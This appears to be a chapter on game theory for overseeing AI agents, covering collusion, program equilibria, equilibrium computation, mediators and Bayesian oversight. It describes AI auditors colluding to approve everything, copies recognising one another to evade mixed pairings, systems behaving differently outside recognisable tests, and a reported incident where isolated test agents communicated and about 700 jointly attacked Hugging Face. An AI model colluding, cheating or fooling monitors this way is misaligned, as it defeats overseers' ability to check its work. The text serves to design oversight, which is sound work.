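Private communication also helps a group stay unpredictable to outsiders. In another of Moreno and Wooders's games, three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win 1 and player 3 loses 2. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 each lose 1 and player 3 wins 2. If everyone flips a fair coin independently, all three match a quarter of the time and player 3 wins 1 on average. If players 1 and 2 secretly share a single coin flip, all three match half the time and player 3's average winnings fall to zero. Without a shared flip, the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, because players 1 and 2 can jointly improve on any equilibrium.

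AI agents have already acted jointly in ways their developer did not intend. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organization METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others.

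That last finding fits poorly with both concepts, which assume that every member of a group gains by joining it. An agent might accept the risk because it expected to get more from the group's discoveries than it put in, or because it valued the group's success for its own sake. It might also have reasoned that agents much like itself would make the same choice.

### Copies of one model

All of these equilibrium concepts assume that one auditor could break a pact while its partner kept to it. This may not be true of two copies of one model, which reach the same verdict if they run the same computation on the same input with no randomness. Neither copy can then collect the bonus, because only two cells of the table can occur: both approve everything and get 1, or both inspect and get 0.8.

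People have long disagreed about whether a copy that understands this should cooperate. As Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) recount in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, because each can reason that the other faces the same problem and will reach the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and thought that knowing the other player to be similarly capable was enough to justify cooperating. The game theorist Ken Binmore rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational, objecting that a rational player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently and to exploit those who play badly.

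The two sides disagree about which outcomes a player should compare. Binmore's side can argue that an auditor's choice does not cause its partner's, and that inspecting yields 0.1 more whatever the partner does. The other side can reply that this comparison relies on combinations of choices that two identical computations cannot produce. Someone who picks a single program for both posts does not need to resolve this disagreement, because that choice determines both verdicts.

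In practice, copies of a language model are often imperfect. Developers usually run them with some randomness, and two copies may receive different instructions or have different histories. Suppose an auditor accepts the superrational argument but thinks its partner will match its choice only with probability m. It then expects a payoff of 0.7 + 0.3m from approving everything and 1.1 − 0.3m from inspecting, so colluding is better only if m is above 2/3.

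### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004) showed how to get cooperation without settling that dispute. Players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the others before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one, which makes it an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

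The simplest cooperating program checks whether the other program is identical to itself. The auditors' version would approve everything if the two match and inspect otherwise. If both auditors submit it, each gets 1. If one submits anything else, the other's program inspects, and the deviator gets at most 0.8. Collusion is therefore an equilibrium despite the bonus, even if the auditors meet only once. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot and credit it to two papers from the 1980s. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* groups such programs with legal contracts, in which each party's commitment depends on the other's, but the programs need no court because their code carries out the threat.

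Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem like the one for repeated games. As Fortnow summarizes it in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, it holds for two players even if the game is played only once. Each auditor can guarantee itself 0.8, so the programs can sustain any play that gives both at least that much. One program could approve everything while the other approves everything 80 per cent of the time and inspects otherwise, for average payoffs of 0.94 and 1.02. Each program would always inspect if the other's code differed from what it expected. Honest inspection is still an equilibrium, so the selection problem arises here too.

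### Proofs instead of identical code

CliqueBot is brittle because two programs that follow the same rule but use different variable names will defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed programs that look for mathematical proofs about their opponents. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

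When two FairBots play each other, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that they cooperate. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, it can also prove the sentence itself. Here the sentence is "both FairBots cooperate". If it is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and the sentence is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the sentence, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

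The argument still works if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages, and even if they use somewhat different systems of logic. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely exploit that program. Before cooperating, a variant called PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits the program that always cooperates.

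These programs have unlimited time to search. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied versions that give up after checking every proof of up to k characters. One of them, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Another, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When k is large, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect, although CUPOD looks like the friendlier design. This happens because, by Löb's theorem, each program can find the proof it is looking for. CUPOD is also easy to exploit when k is small, because ten characters, for example, are too few to prove that even an unconditional defector will defect. Critch and colleagues conclude that designers cannot yet rely on intuition to predict the outcome of a single such game.

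Searching through every possible proof is too slow to be practical, so Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed simulation instead. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would act against it and does the same, much as tit for tat copies the opponent's last move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, after about 20 steps on average if ε is 5 per cent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that this method cannot reach all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, even with two players. With three players and the same ε, a program that simulates both of the others starts 1.9 new simulations on average at each step, so the process can grow without end.

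### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88 per cent of its answers correct when they hid the names of the strategies and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Newer models would probably do better.

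They then had pairs of agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other over ten rounds. In each round, the programs could read each other's code and played ten turns. The agents then saw the results and wrote new programs for the next round. Some agents were told just to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

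In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Their programs read the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Repetition therefore probably explains the cooperation in this experiment better than program equilibrium does. A one-shot version would be a better test of whether models can collude by reading each other's code.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs with only partial information about their opponents. They used eight small programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, and gave each one probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, a measure of its caution. The researchers varied transparency from 0, where a program was told nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it was told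 exactly which program it faced. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α at 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs, with α at 0.5, needed much less information. Their threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about the code's text. With α at 1, programs cooperated fully only under complete transparency.

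The exact thresholds provide little evidence about real systems because they come from eight toy programs, and some of the outcomes depend on the answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about that answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold.

Their theorem about undetectable deviations applies more widely. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes any action the player likes. The pure equilibria then lead to the same outcomes as in the original game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Partial information about a program therefore helps only if it reveals something about what the program will do. Two auditors that can only test each other on sample outputs cannot rely on a pact if each can recognize the samples and behave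 differently elsewhere. An overseer cannot rely on such tests either if the system being tested can do the same.

### Whether transparency helps the overseer or the colluders

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner favour agents that act through readable code, partly because regulators and security teams can inspect it. An overseer who read the auditors' programs would easily spot a line that approves everything when the partner's file is identical. But if the auditors can read the published programs too, they have what they need to collude. Tools for interpreting the internal workings of neural networks could also help both overseers and colluding agents. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help identify the features of a model that let other agents predict its behaviour.

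Transparency between players makes it easier for them to cooperate, whether they are developers holding each other to a safe pace or auditors agreeing to stop checking. The operator should therefore inspect auditors closely while telling them as little as possible about their partners.

Secrecy is harder to maintain between copies, because they can coordinate without exchanging anything. An operator can still discourage collusion by mixing the pairs. Suppose that with probability q an auditor's partner is a copy that does whatever the auditor does, and otherwise it is a different model that always inspects. Approving everything then has an average payoff of 0.7 + 0.3q and inspecting has a payoff of 0.8, so collusion is unprofitable as long as fewer than a third of partners are copies. This requires honest auditors that are not copies. It also fails if an auditor can recognize its copies,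 for example from the style of their reports, because it can then approve everything when paired with a copy and inspect when paired with a different model.

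## Finding an equilibrium: computation, learning and correlated equilibrium

The earlier examples used tables small enough to solve by hand. Nash's theorem guarantees that a table with thousands of rows also has an equilibrium, but its proof gives no quick way to find one. If nobody can calculate the equilibrium, a regulator cannot forecast it and an engineer cannot check that it is a good one. Neither calculation nor learning reliably finds an equilibrium in general games, although economists often argue that players will reach one through trial and error.

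### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

Once we know which actions each player in a two-player game uses in equilibrium, we can set the expected payoffs of the actions a player uses equal to each other, which gives linear equations for the probabilities. Finding those actions is harder. A player with two actions can use one, the other or both, but a player with 50 actions can use any of about 10¹⁵ combinations, and two such players give about 10³⁰ pairs to check. Some algorithms are more efficient than checking every pair, but none is known to run in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the payoff table) on every game.

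Computer scientists have good evidence that no such algorithm exists. The evidence rests on a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined largely to capture the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. The class is defined by a search problem on a vast set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A quick rule gives the neighbours of any point, and one known point has an arrow out but none in. The path from that point can never run back into itself, so it must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end. Following the arrows will eventually reach one, but if each point's label has 100 binary digits, the path may have about 10³⁰ steps. PPAD contains every search problem that an efficient procedure can translate into this one.

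A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and every other problem in the class translates into it. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The complexity of computing a Nash equilibrium* (2005) that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Equilibrium probabilities in such games can be irrational numbers, so the theorem allows a tiny error. Two teams soon extended the result to three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two-player games, which many researchers had hoped would be easier. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, 2007) presents the result in full. The proof builds a game in which every equilibrium simulates a given circuit, gate by gate. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

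Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that finding an equilibrium does not fit the more familiar label for hard problems, NP-complete, because that label applies to yes-or-no questions and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. However, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) cites proofs that telling whether a two-player game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. A regulator who has found a safe equilibrium faces this problem when checking whether it is the only one.

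An ε-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching when payoffs run from 0 to 1, might be good enough. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding one remains PPAD-complete even if ε shrinks only as a fixed power of the number of actions. For a small constant ε, such as 1 per cent, a known algorithm takes roughly n to the power log n steps, where n is the number of actions. With 1,000 actions and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for an algorithm that takes n³. Tim Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), describe a proof by Aviad Rubinstein that, under a plausible assumption, no algorithm can be much faster once ε is small enough. Fast algorithms can guarantee an ε of about a third, but a player that could gain a third of the whole payoff range would have a strong reason to switch.

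Two-player zero-sum games are the great exception. Each player can look for the mixed strategy with the best worst case, without having to guess what the other will do. If the row player uses action i with probability xᵢ and gets aᵢⱼ when the column player uses action j, its problem is to

`maximize v subject to Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ v for every j, with Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0`

Everything here is linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most the row player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff to which the column player can hold it, so the two solutions together form an equilibrium. This exception applies only to two-player games, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who has no choices and receives minus the sum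 of the other two payoffs.

### Two learners that never settle

Learners may fail to reach an equilibrium even when a computer can find it immediately. Suppose an auditor can check one of two log files each day, and an AI agent hides an error in one of them. The auditor gets 1 if it picks the right file and −1 if it picks the wrong one, and the agent gets the opposite. This game is called matching pennies, and in its only equilibrium each side chooses each file with probability 1/2.

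In this example, the auditor shifts probability each day toward the file the agent has been favouring, by half of the agent's distance from 50 per cent. The agent shifts probability away from the file the auditor has been favouring, by the same rule. The auditor starts with a 70 per cent probability of checking file 1, and the agent starts at 50 per cent.

| Day | Auditor checks file 1 | Agent uses file 1 | Distance from equilibrium, in points |
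|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 22 |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | 25 |
| 3 | 55% | 22.5% | 28 |
| 4 | 41% | 20% | 31 |
| 5 | 26% | 24% | 35 |
| 6 | 13% | 36% | 39 |

The agent abandons file 1, the auditor follows it to file 2, and by day 5 the agent is returning to file 1, which the auditor has nearly stopped checking. Each side responds sensibly to what the other has just been doing, yet together they spiral away from equilibrium, with the distance growing by about 12 per cent a day. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it, and with infinitely small steps the two sides circle the equilibrium for ever at a constant distance. Agarwal and colleagues feared the same thing for their solver and auditor.

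Several methods do provably converge in zero-sum games. In one of them, the extra-gradient method, each side responds to the position the other would reach with its next step, instead of the other's current position. The distance in this example then shrinks by about 10 per cent a day.

### What no learning rule can guarantee

A learning rule is uncoupled if the way each player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs. The auditor's rule above is uncoupled because it uses only what the agent does and the auditor's own rewards. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule that responds to current strategies is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Most learning between separately owned AI systems would be uncoupled, since firms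 seldom tell one another what their systems are rewarded for.

Players can get around this theorem with randomness and memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can be sure of eventually reaching a pure equilibrium if one exists. Under one such rule, a player repeats its action if no player changed its action between those two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks at random. This search is blind, and ten components with ten actions each have ten billion possible combinations.

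Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules, so players may know everything about one another's payoffs. The theorem still rules out convergence, but only for rules that are continuous, deterministic and without memory, and it establishes failure in only one game, a relative of rock-paper-scissors with two players and three actions each. The equilibria of that game form a closed loop, while the space of all mixed strategies is solid, with no holes. If every starting point flowed smoothly onto the loop and stayed there, the flow would shrink a solid body onto a loop without tearing it. That is impossible, so some starting points must end up elsewhere.

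A continuous loop of equilibria depends on exact payoffs, and almost any small change to them breaks the loop into separate points. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), a longer earlier version of the paper, extended the result to approximate equilibria, for any ε up to about 0.09, and to a region of games around the original one. This extension is much weaker than it sounds, because its definition of success requires the approximate equilibria to be exactly the places where the process can linger or return. A process that headed straight for one exact equilibrium would fail this test, even though the players would end up where an engineer wanted them.

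Such processes do exist in games without coincidences. As Milionis and colleagues themselves pointed out, one can choose an equilibrium and have the players move toward it in a straight line. This is flawed as an account of learning because, as Biggar and colleagues show, calculating a single step is as hard as solving the whole game. They found a fast algorithm that locates any equilibria lying on a given line. If the players could quickly work out which direction to move in, an analyst could draw a line in that direction and use the algorithm to find the equilibrium.

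Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, and that a rule that converges in every game and has easily computed steps would make every problem in PPAD easy to solve. They have not proved the conjecture, and they give reasons to think that the usual style of proof cannot prove it. One difficulty is that such a rule might still need exponentially many steps, and nothing now known rules this out. Learning does converge in several special classes of games, including potential games, two-player zero-sum games (with a suitable rule) and two-player games in which one player has only two actions.

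### Whether what cannot be computed can govern

Aaronson argues that if the existence of equilibria matters in debates about free markets and government intervention, the difficulty of finding them should matter too. If players in every game quickly reached equilibrium by following rules that a computer could also follow, a computer could find the equilibrium quickly by simulating them. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore present their theorem as evidence that convergence takes prohibitively long in some games. On this view, a regulator who assumes that a large market of AI agents is in equilibrium is assuming that the agents have solved a problem that no known computer could solve.

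The argument is sound but narrower than it seems, because PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result. If PPAD is hard, no method is fast on every game, but some methods may still be fast on the games people care about. In the congestion game with two clusters, the jobs go from a 60–40 split to equilibrium in 39 moves. Inspection games and simple race models have two or three actions per player, and anyone who knows the payoffs can solve them in minutes.

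Structure does not always make an equilibrium easy to reach, though. In some larger congestion games, jobs that move one at a time can need exponentially many moves before they stop. Theorists have also shown that small random changes to the payoffs do not make the general problem of finding a Nash equilibrium easy, so the difficulty is not confined to a few unusual games.

The difficulty of computing an equilibrium is therefore most serious when the aim is to forecast the behaviour of many varied agents with many options, in a game nobody designed. It is much less of a problem for an engineer, who can choose a game with a potential function, for instance by using difference rewards.

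### Making the problem small enough for language models

A language model's strategies can't be listed in a table because they include every text it could write. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead divide people into groups, train a model to answer as each group would, and define an agent's strategy as a set of weights on those groups. Their example is a population of agents that run social media accounts. An agent gains more by speaking for larger groups, and loses if it mixes groups whose answers conflict or if its weights resemble those of other agents.

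With payoffs of this form, Wang and colleagues can write the equilibrium as a formula. It is simple when there are only two groups, because the penalty for conflict is then the same for every mixture. If M agents face the same incentives, and the groups make up shares a₁ and a₂ of the users, the weights satisfy

`w₁ − w₂ = β_A(a₁ − a₂) / [(M − 1)β_D]`

where β_A is the reward for reach and β_D the penalty for resembling others. Take 11 agents, a 70–30 split of users and a β_D of 1. When β_A is 10, each agent gives the minority a weight of 30 per cent. When β_A is 20, the weight is 10 per cent, and from 25 upward it is zero. A platform that turns up the reward for reach can thus silence a group without any agent being biased against it.

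The full model has a second route to exclusion. In one set of calculations with personality types as the groups, the most common type almost disappeared when the penalty for conflict was high, because its answers clashed most with everyone else's. Raising β_D from 0 to 1 greatly reduced the exclusion of another type. Wang and colleagues also report that exclusion is more common with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It occurred in 4.5 per cent of the incentive settings they tried for one such model and 0.5 per cent for its ordinary counterpart. The choice of model affects only the estimates of how far the groups' answers conflict, from which the formula calculates the outcome. No model played the game, so the difference doesn't show that reasoning models play more ruthlessly.

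The formula also gives only one kind of equilibrium, in which every agent gives some weight to every group, so it does not settle which equilibrium the agents would reach. In the two-group example with a β_A of 10, it is also an equilibrium for eight agents to speak only for the majority and three only for the minority. Both groups are then represented, even though each agent ignores one of them. Wang and colleagues set such equilibria aside as cases in which exclusion is inevitable, so their maps may overstate the danger of exclusion.

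### Correlated equilibrium

Another response to these difficulties is to ask for less than a Nash equilibrium. Robert Aumann proposed correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying when the others obey. Formally, a distribution p over combinations of actions qualifies if, for every player i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend to it and every alternative aᵢ′,

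`Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)·[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0`

where the sum runs over everything the others might do, a₋ᵢ.

Suppose two agents want the same compute node, and each can claim it or yield. If both claim it, their jobs crash. If both yield, they share it.

| | B claims | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A claims | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| A yields | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The game has two pure equilibria, in which one agent claims and the other yields, and each agent prefers the one where it claims. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent claims with probability 1/3. If B claims with probability q, A expects 7(1 − q) from claiming and 2q + 6(1 − q) from yielding, and these are equal when q is 1/3. Each agent then expects 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine.

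Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each agent only its own move. An agent told to claim knows that the other was told to yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. An agent told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to have been told to claim or to yield. It expects (2 + 6)/2 = 4 from obeying and (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 from claiming. Both agents therefore obey, so they never crash, and each averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

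The messages must be private. If an agent told to yield learned that the other had been told the same, it would claim the node and get 7 instead of 6. With a public coin toss, the mediator could only alternate between the two pure equilibria, giving each agent an average of 4.5, which is less than they would get by playing the mixed equilibrium without a mediator.

Finding a correlated equilibrium is easy because the mediator chooses the joint distribution directly, and every condition the distribution must meet is linear in the probabilities p. A Nash equilibrium must meet the same conditions with the players randomizing independently, so each p is a product of the players' separate probabilities and the conditions are no longer linear. For two players with 50 actions each, solving a linear program with 2,500 unknowns and 4,900 obedience conditions gives a correlated equilibrium. The program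 always has a solution because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. With many players, the table of action combinations becomes enormous, and researchers need methods that avoid writing it out.

A linear program can also find the best correlated equilibrium. In the compute example, both agents yield half the time and each claims alone a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 5.25 each. But an agent told to yield is exactly indifferent between yielding and claiming, so even a tiny error in the payoffs could make it disobey. The even split lowers the average payoff by 0.25, though an agent told to yield does 0.5 better by obeying. An engineer who is unsure of the payoffs should therefore use the even split.

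### Learners that minimize regret

Learners can approach correlated equilibrium without a mediator. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing its best single action. Suppose that over 300 rounds the two agents both yielded 200 times and each claimed the node alone 50 times. A earned 1,200 when both yielded, 350 when it claimed alone and 100 when B claimed alone, for a total of 1,650. If A had always claimed, it would have earned 7 in each of the 250 rounds in which B yielded, or 1,750. Its regret is therefore 100, or 1/3 per round, and a learner that minimizes regret would start to claim more often.

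Many simple algorithms drive average regret to zero whatever the other players do. If all the players use one, their record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions that satisfy a weaker condition, in which a player must decide whether to obey before it hears the recommendation:

`Σ p(a)·[uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0`

The sum is over all combinations of actions a. For the proof, let p(a) be the fraction of rounds in which the players chose a. The left side is then minus player i's average regret for not having always played aᵢ′.

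To reach correlated equilibrium rather than the coarse version, a learner needs to check, for each of its actions, whether it would have done better by playing some other action every time it played that one. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) gives a rule of this kind. A player either repeats its last action or switches to another with a probability proportional to its regret for not having made that replacement in the past. The rule is uncoupled, so uncoupled learners can reach correlated equilibrium, whereas Hart and Mas-Colell later proved that they cannot reach Nash equilibrium. When each player has only two actions, as in the compute game, coarse and ordinary correlated equilibrium are the same.

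The guarantee covers the record as a whole, and Milionis and colleagues stress that it reveals little about any given day. Average regret can vanish while behaviour cycles or becomes formally chaotic. In the game with two log files, the auditor's checks can average half on each file over a full cycle, even though it checks file 1 only 13 per cent of the time on day 6. Averages are often what matters for sharing compute, but not for an auditor trying to catch a single disastrous action. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes describing learners by all the states to which they can keep returning, allowing for arbitrarily small nudges. This represents cycles more faithfully, but for learners that circle in matching pennies it includes every state, so it does not narrow the forecast.

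### Mediators for AI agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz's 2026 position paper, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, applies mediators to an earlier decision, namely which AI agent to deploy. It treats the agents' owners as the players, and their choices of model, prompt and tools as the strategies. The mediator might be a platform on which the agents negotiate.

Their main case uses data on language models bargaining with one another. Two owners, Alice and Bob, each pick one of 13 models, and the payoffs are the models' average results across many bargaining settings. The only Nash equilibrium gives the two owners a combined payoff of about 0.073. If the platform allows only Google's Gemini models, except one old version, the combined payoff at equilibrium rises by 11 per cent. Allowing the old version as well creates a second equilibrium that is worse than having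 no restriction.

The other mediator recommends a pair of models at random and gives the owners vouchers if both follow the advice. Madmon and Tennenholtz find the best scheme with a linear program whose constraints are the obedience conditions of correlated equilibrium, with the vouchers added to the reward for obeying. The combined payoff rises to 0.0952, about 30 per cent above the unmediated equilibrium. The vouchers cost 0.0073, so the net gain is closer to 20 per cent. The figures do not separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the vouchers. They are also calculated from past data, so no real owner had to decide whether to obey.

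A promise of payment can also work without costing anything. In another example, two owners must choose the same format for their agents' messages but prefer different ones. In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025), the mediator promises one owner a bonus if it alone uses the first format. That format becomes the owner's dominant strategy, the other owner follows, and the mediator never pays. In the 2026 version, the mediator promises both owners a bonus, so that neither has to predict what the other will do. Either way, the owners must believe that the mediator would pay if it had to.

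Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that markets may correct themselves, that a clumsy mediator can do harm, and that mediation may leave some parties worse off. In one of their examples, banning a pricing tool raises the combined payoff of two bargainers from 7.80 to 8.47, but the payoff of the bargainer who had been using the tool falls from 3.90 to 3.85.

Recommendations also depend on trust in the mediator. Suppose the mediator of the compute node announces equal odds but always tells A to claim and B to yield. B gets 2 each time it yields and would get 0 by claiming, so it does best to obey even after it notices the fraud. Its obedience is no evidence that the mediator is fair. Even an honest mediator has to choose among many correlated equilibria, some of which favour A and some B, and the mathematics does not determine which to choose. The game also keeps the equilibria it had without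 a mediator. If each agent expects the other to ignore the messages and claim a third of the time, ignoring them is a best response.

The mediator must also know the payoffs. Suppose it believes that claiming the node alone is worth 7 to A, but the true value is 9. The mediator calculates that A does better by 0.5 if it obeys "yield", but A actually expects 4.5 from claiming and only 4 from obeying, so the scheme breaks down.

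## When goals, beliefs and options are unknown

The mediator of the compute node failed because it had one payoff wrong. People who oversee AI systems often know much less than the mediator did. They may not know a system's goals, what it expects others to do, or everything it can do. Game theorists have a standard method for handling unknown goals, but it relies on shared beliefs and leaves out options that nobody has thought of.

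### A system that may or may not be aligned

In papers published in 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players do not know one another's payoffs. He gave each player a type, which stands for its private information, such as its goals, abilities and beliefs. Chance draws the types from a known distribution, and each player learns only its own. A player's strategy specifies what it would do for each type it might have.

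In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player gets the highest expected payoff it can, given its beliefs about the others' types. In symbols, for every player i, every type tᵢ and every alternative action aᵢ,

`Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ)·[uᵢ(s*(t), t) − uᵢ(aᵢ, s*₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t)] ≥ 0`

where the sum runs over the other players' possible types, and p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) is the probability that player i assigns to them once it knows its own type.

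Suppose an overseer receives work from an AI system that is aligned with probability p. An aligned system shares the overseer's aims and always complies, while a misaligned one gains by cheating. Checking the work lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and prevents any harm, while undetected cheating lowers that payoff by 10. If the system is misaligned, the payoffs are as follows, with the system's first.

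| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| System complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| System cheats | −3, −1 | 1, −10 |

The overseer does not know which kind of system it has, so it weighs the cost of a check against the overall chance of cheating. It is indifferent between checking and not checking when that chance is 10 per cent. A misaligned system is indifferent between cheating and not cheating when the overseer checks 25 per cent of the time. The equilibrium therefore depends on p in an odd way.

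| Chance that the system is aligned | A misaligned system cheats | Overseer checks | Cheating overall | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 91% | 100% | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| 95% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

If the chance that the system is aligned is below 90 per cent, raising it does not reduce cheating, because a misaligned system can cheat more often before checking becomes worthwhile. Just above 90 per cent, the overseer stops checking and undetected cheating rises.

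A clean check is also weak evidence of alignment. When p is 50 per cent, a misaligned system complies 80 per cent of the time, so one clean check raises the probability of alignment only to 56 per cent.

The overseer does better with a binding commitment, as in the inspection game between solver and auditor. If it commits to checking 26 per cent of the work, even a misaligned system always complies. The overseer then loses 0.26 per piece of work, compared with 1 at any equilibrium where p is below 90 per cent. The commitment is worthwhile unless p is above about 97 per cent, so the overseer needs only a rough idea of p. It must still know what a misaligned system would gain by cheating.

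### Where shared beliefs come from

The equilibrium calculation assumes that the overseer and the system agree on p. Harsanyi's method usually includes a common prior, in which all players assign the same probabilities to the types before learning their own. Without a common prior, the result can be much worse. If the overseer puts p at 95 per cent when the true figure is 50 per cent, it never checks. A misaligned system that knows this always cheats, so half of the work is bad.

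People who have lived through the same history may have similar expectations of one another. Independently built AI agents have less reason to, because their developers use different data and training methods and because one agent can rarely observe another's private information. Agents may reasonably arrive at different estimates of one another, and they can do each other serious harm when they do.

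Suppose one firm's agent demands 2 from another firm's agent and threatens to do 10 worth of damage if the target refuses. Some agents can bind themselves to carry out such a threat and others can only bluff, but the target can't tell which kind it faces. It gives in if it thinks the chance of a binding threat is above 20 per cent. An agent that can bind itself does so only if it expects the target to give in. If both agents put the chance at 10 per cent, the target would refuse, so the threatening agent doesn't bind itself. If both put it at 30 per cent, the target gives in. But if the threatening agent assumes 30 per cent and the target assumes 10, the threatening agent binds itself, the target refuses, and the damage is done, even though each agent acted sensibly on its own estimate.

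Developers could try to prevent this by agreeing in advance on how their agents should turn shared data into probabilities. Averaging the agents' reported estimates would not work, because the target of the threat gains by claiming to doubt it. Full agreement would mean designing the two agents together, which rivals are unlikely to do.

A common prior would not solve the equilibrium selection problem. In the game with one compute node, suppose two developers each train their agents with partners that have learned to yield. Both sets of agents learn to claim the node, which is their part of an equilibrium where one agent claims and the other yields. When the two developers' agents meet, both claim the node and their jobs crash. Testing an agent only with partners from its own developer would not reveal this problem.

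### Mistakes that never come to light

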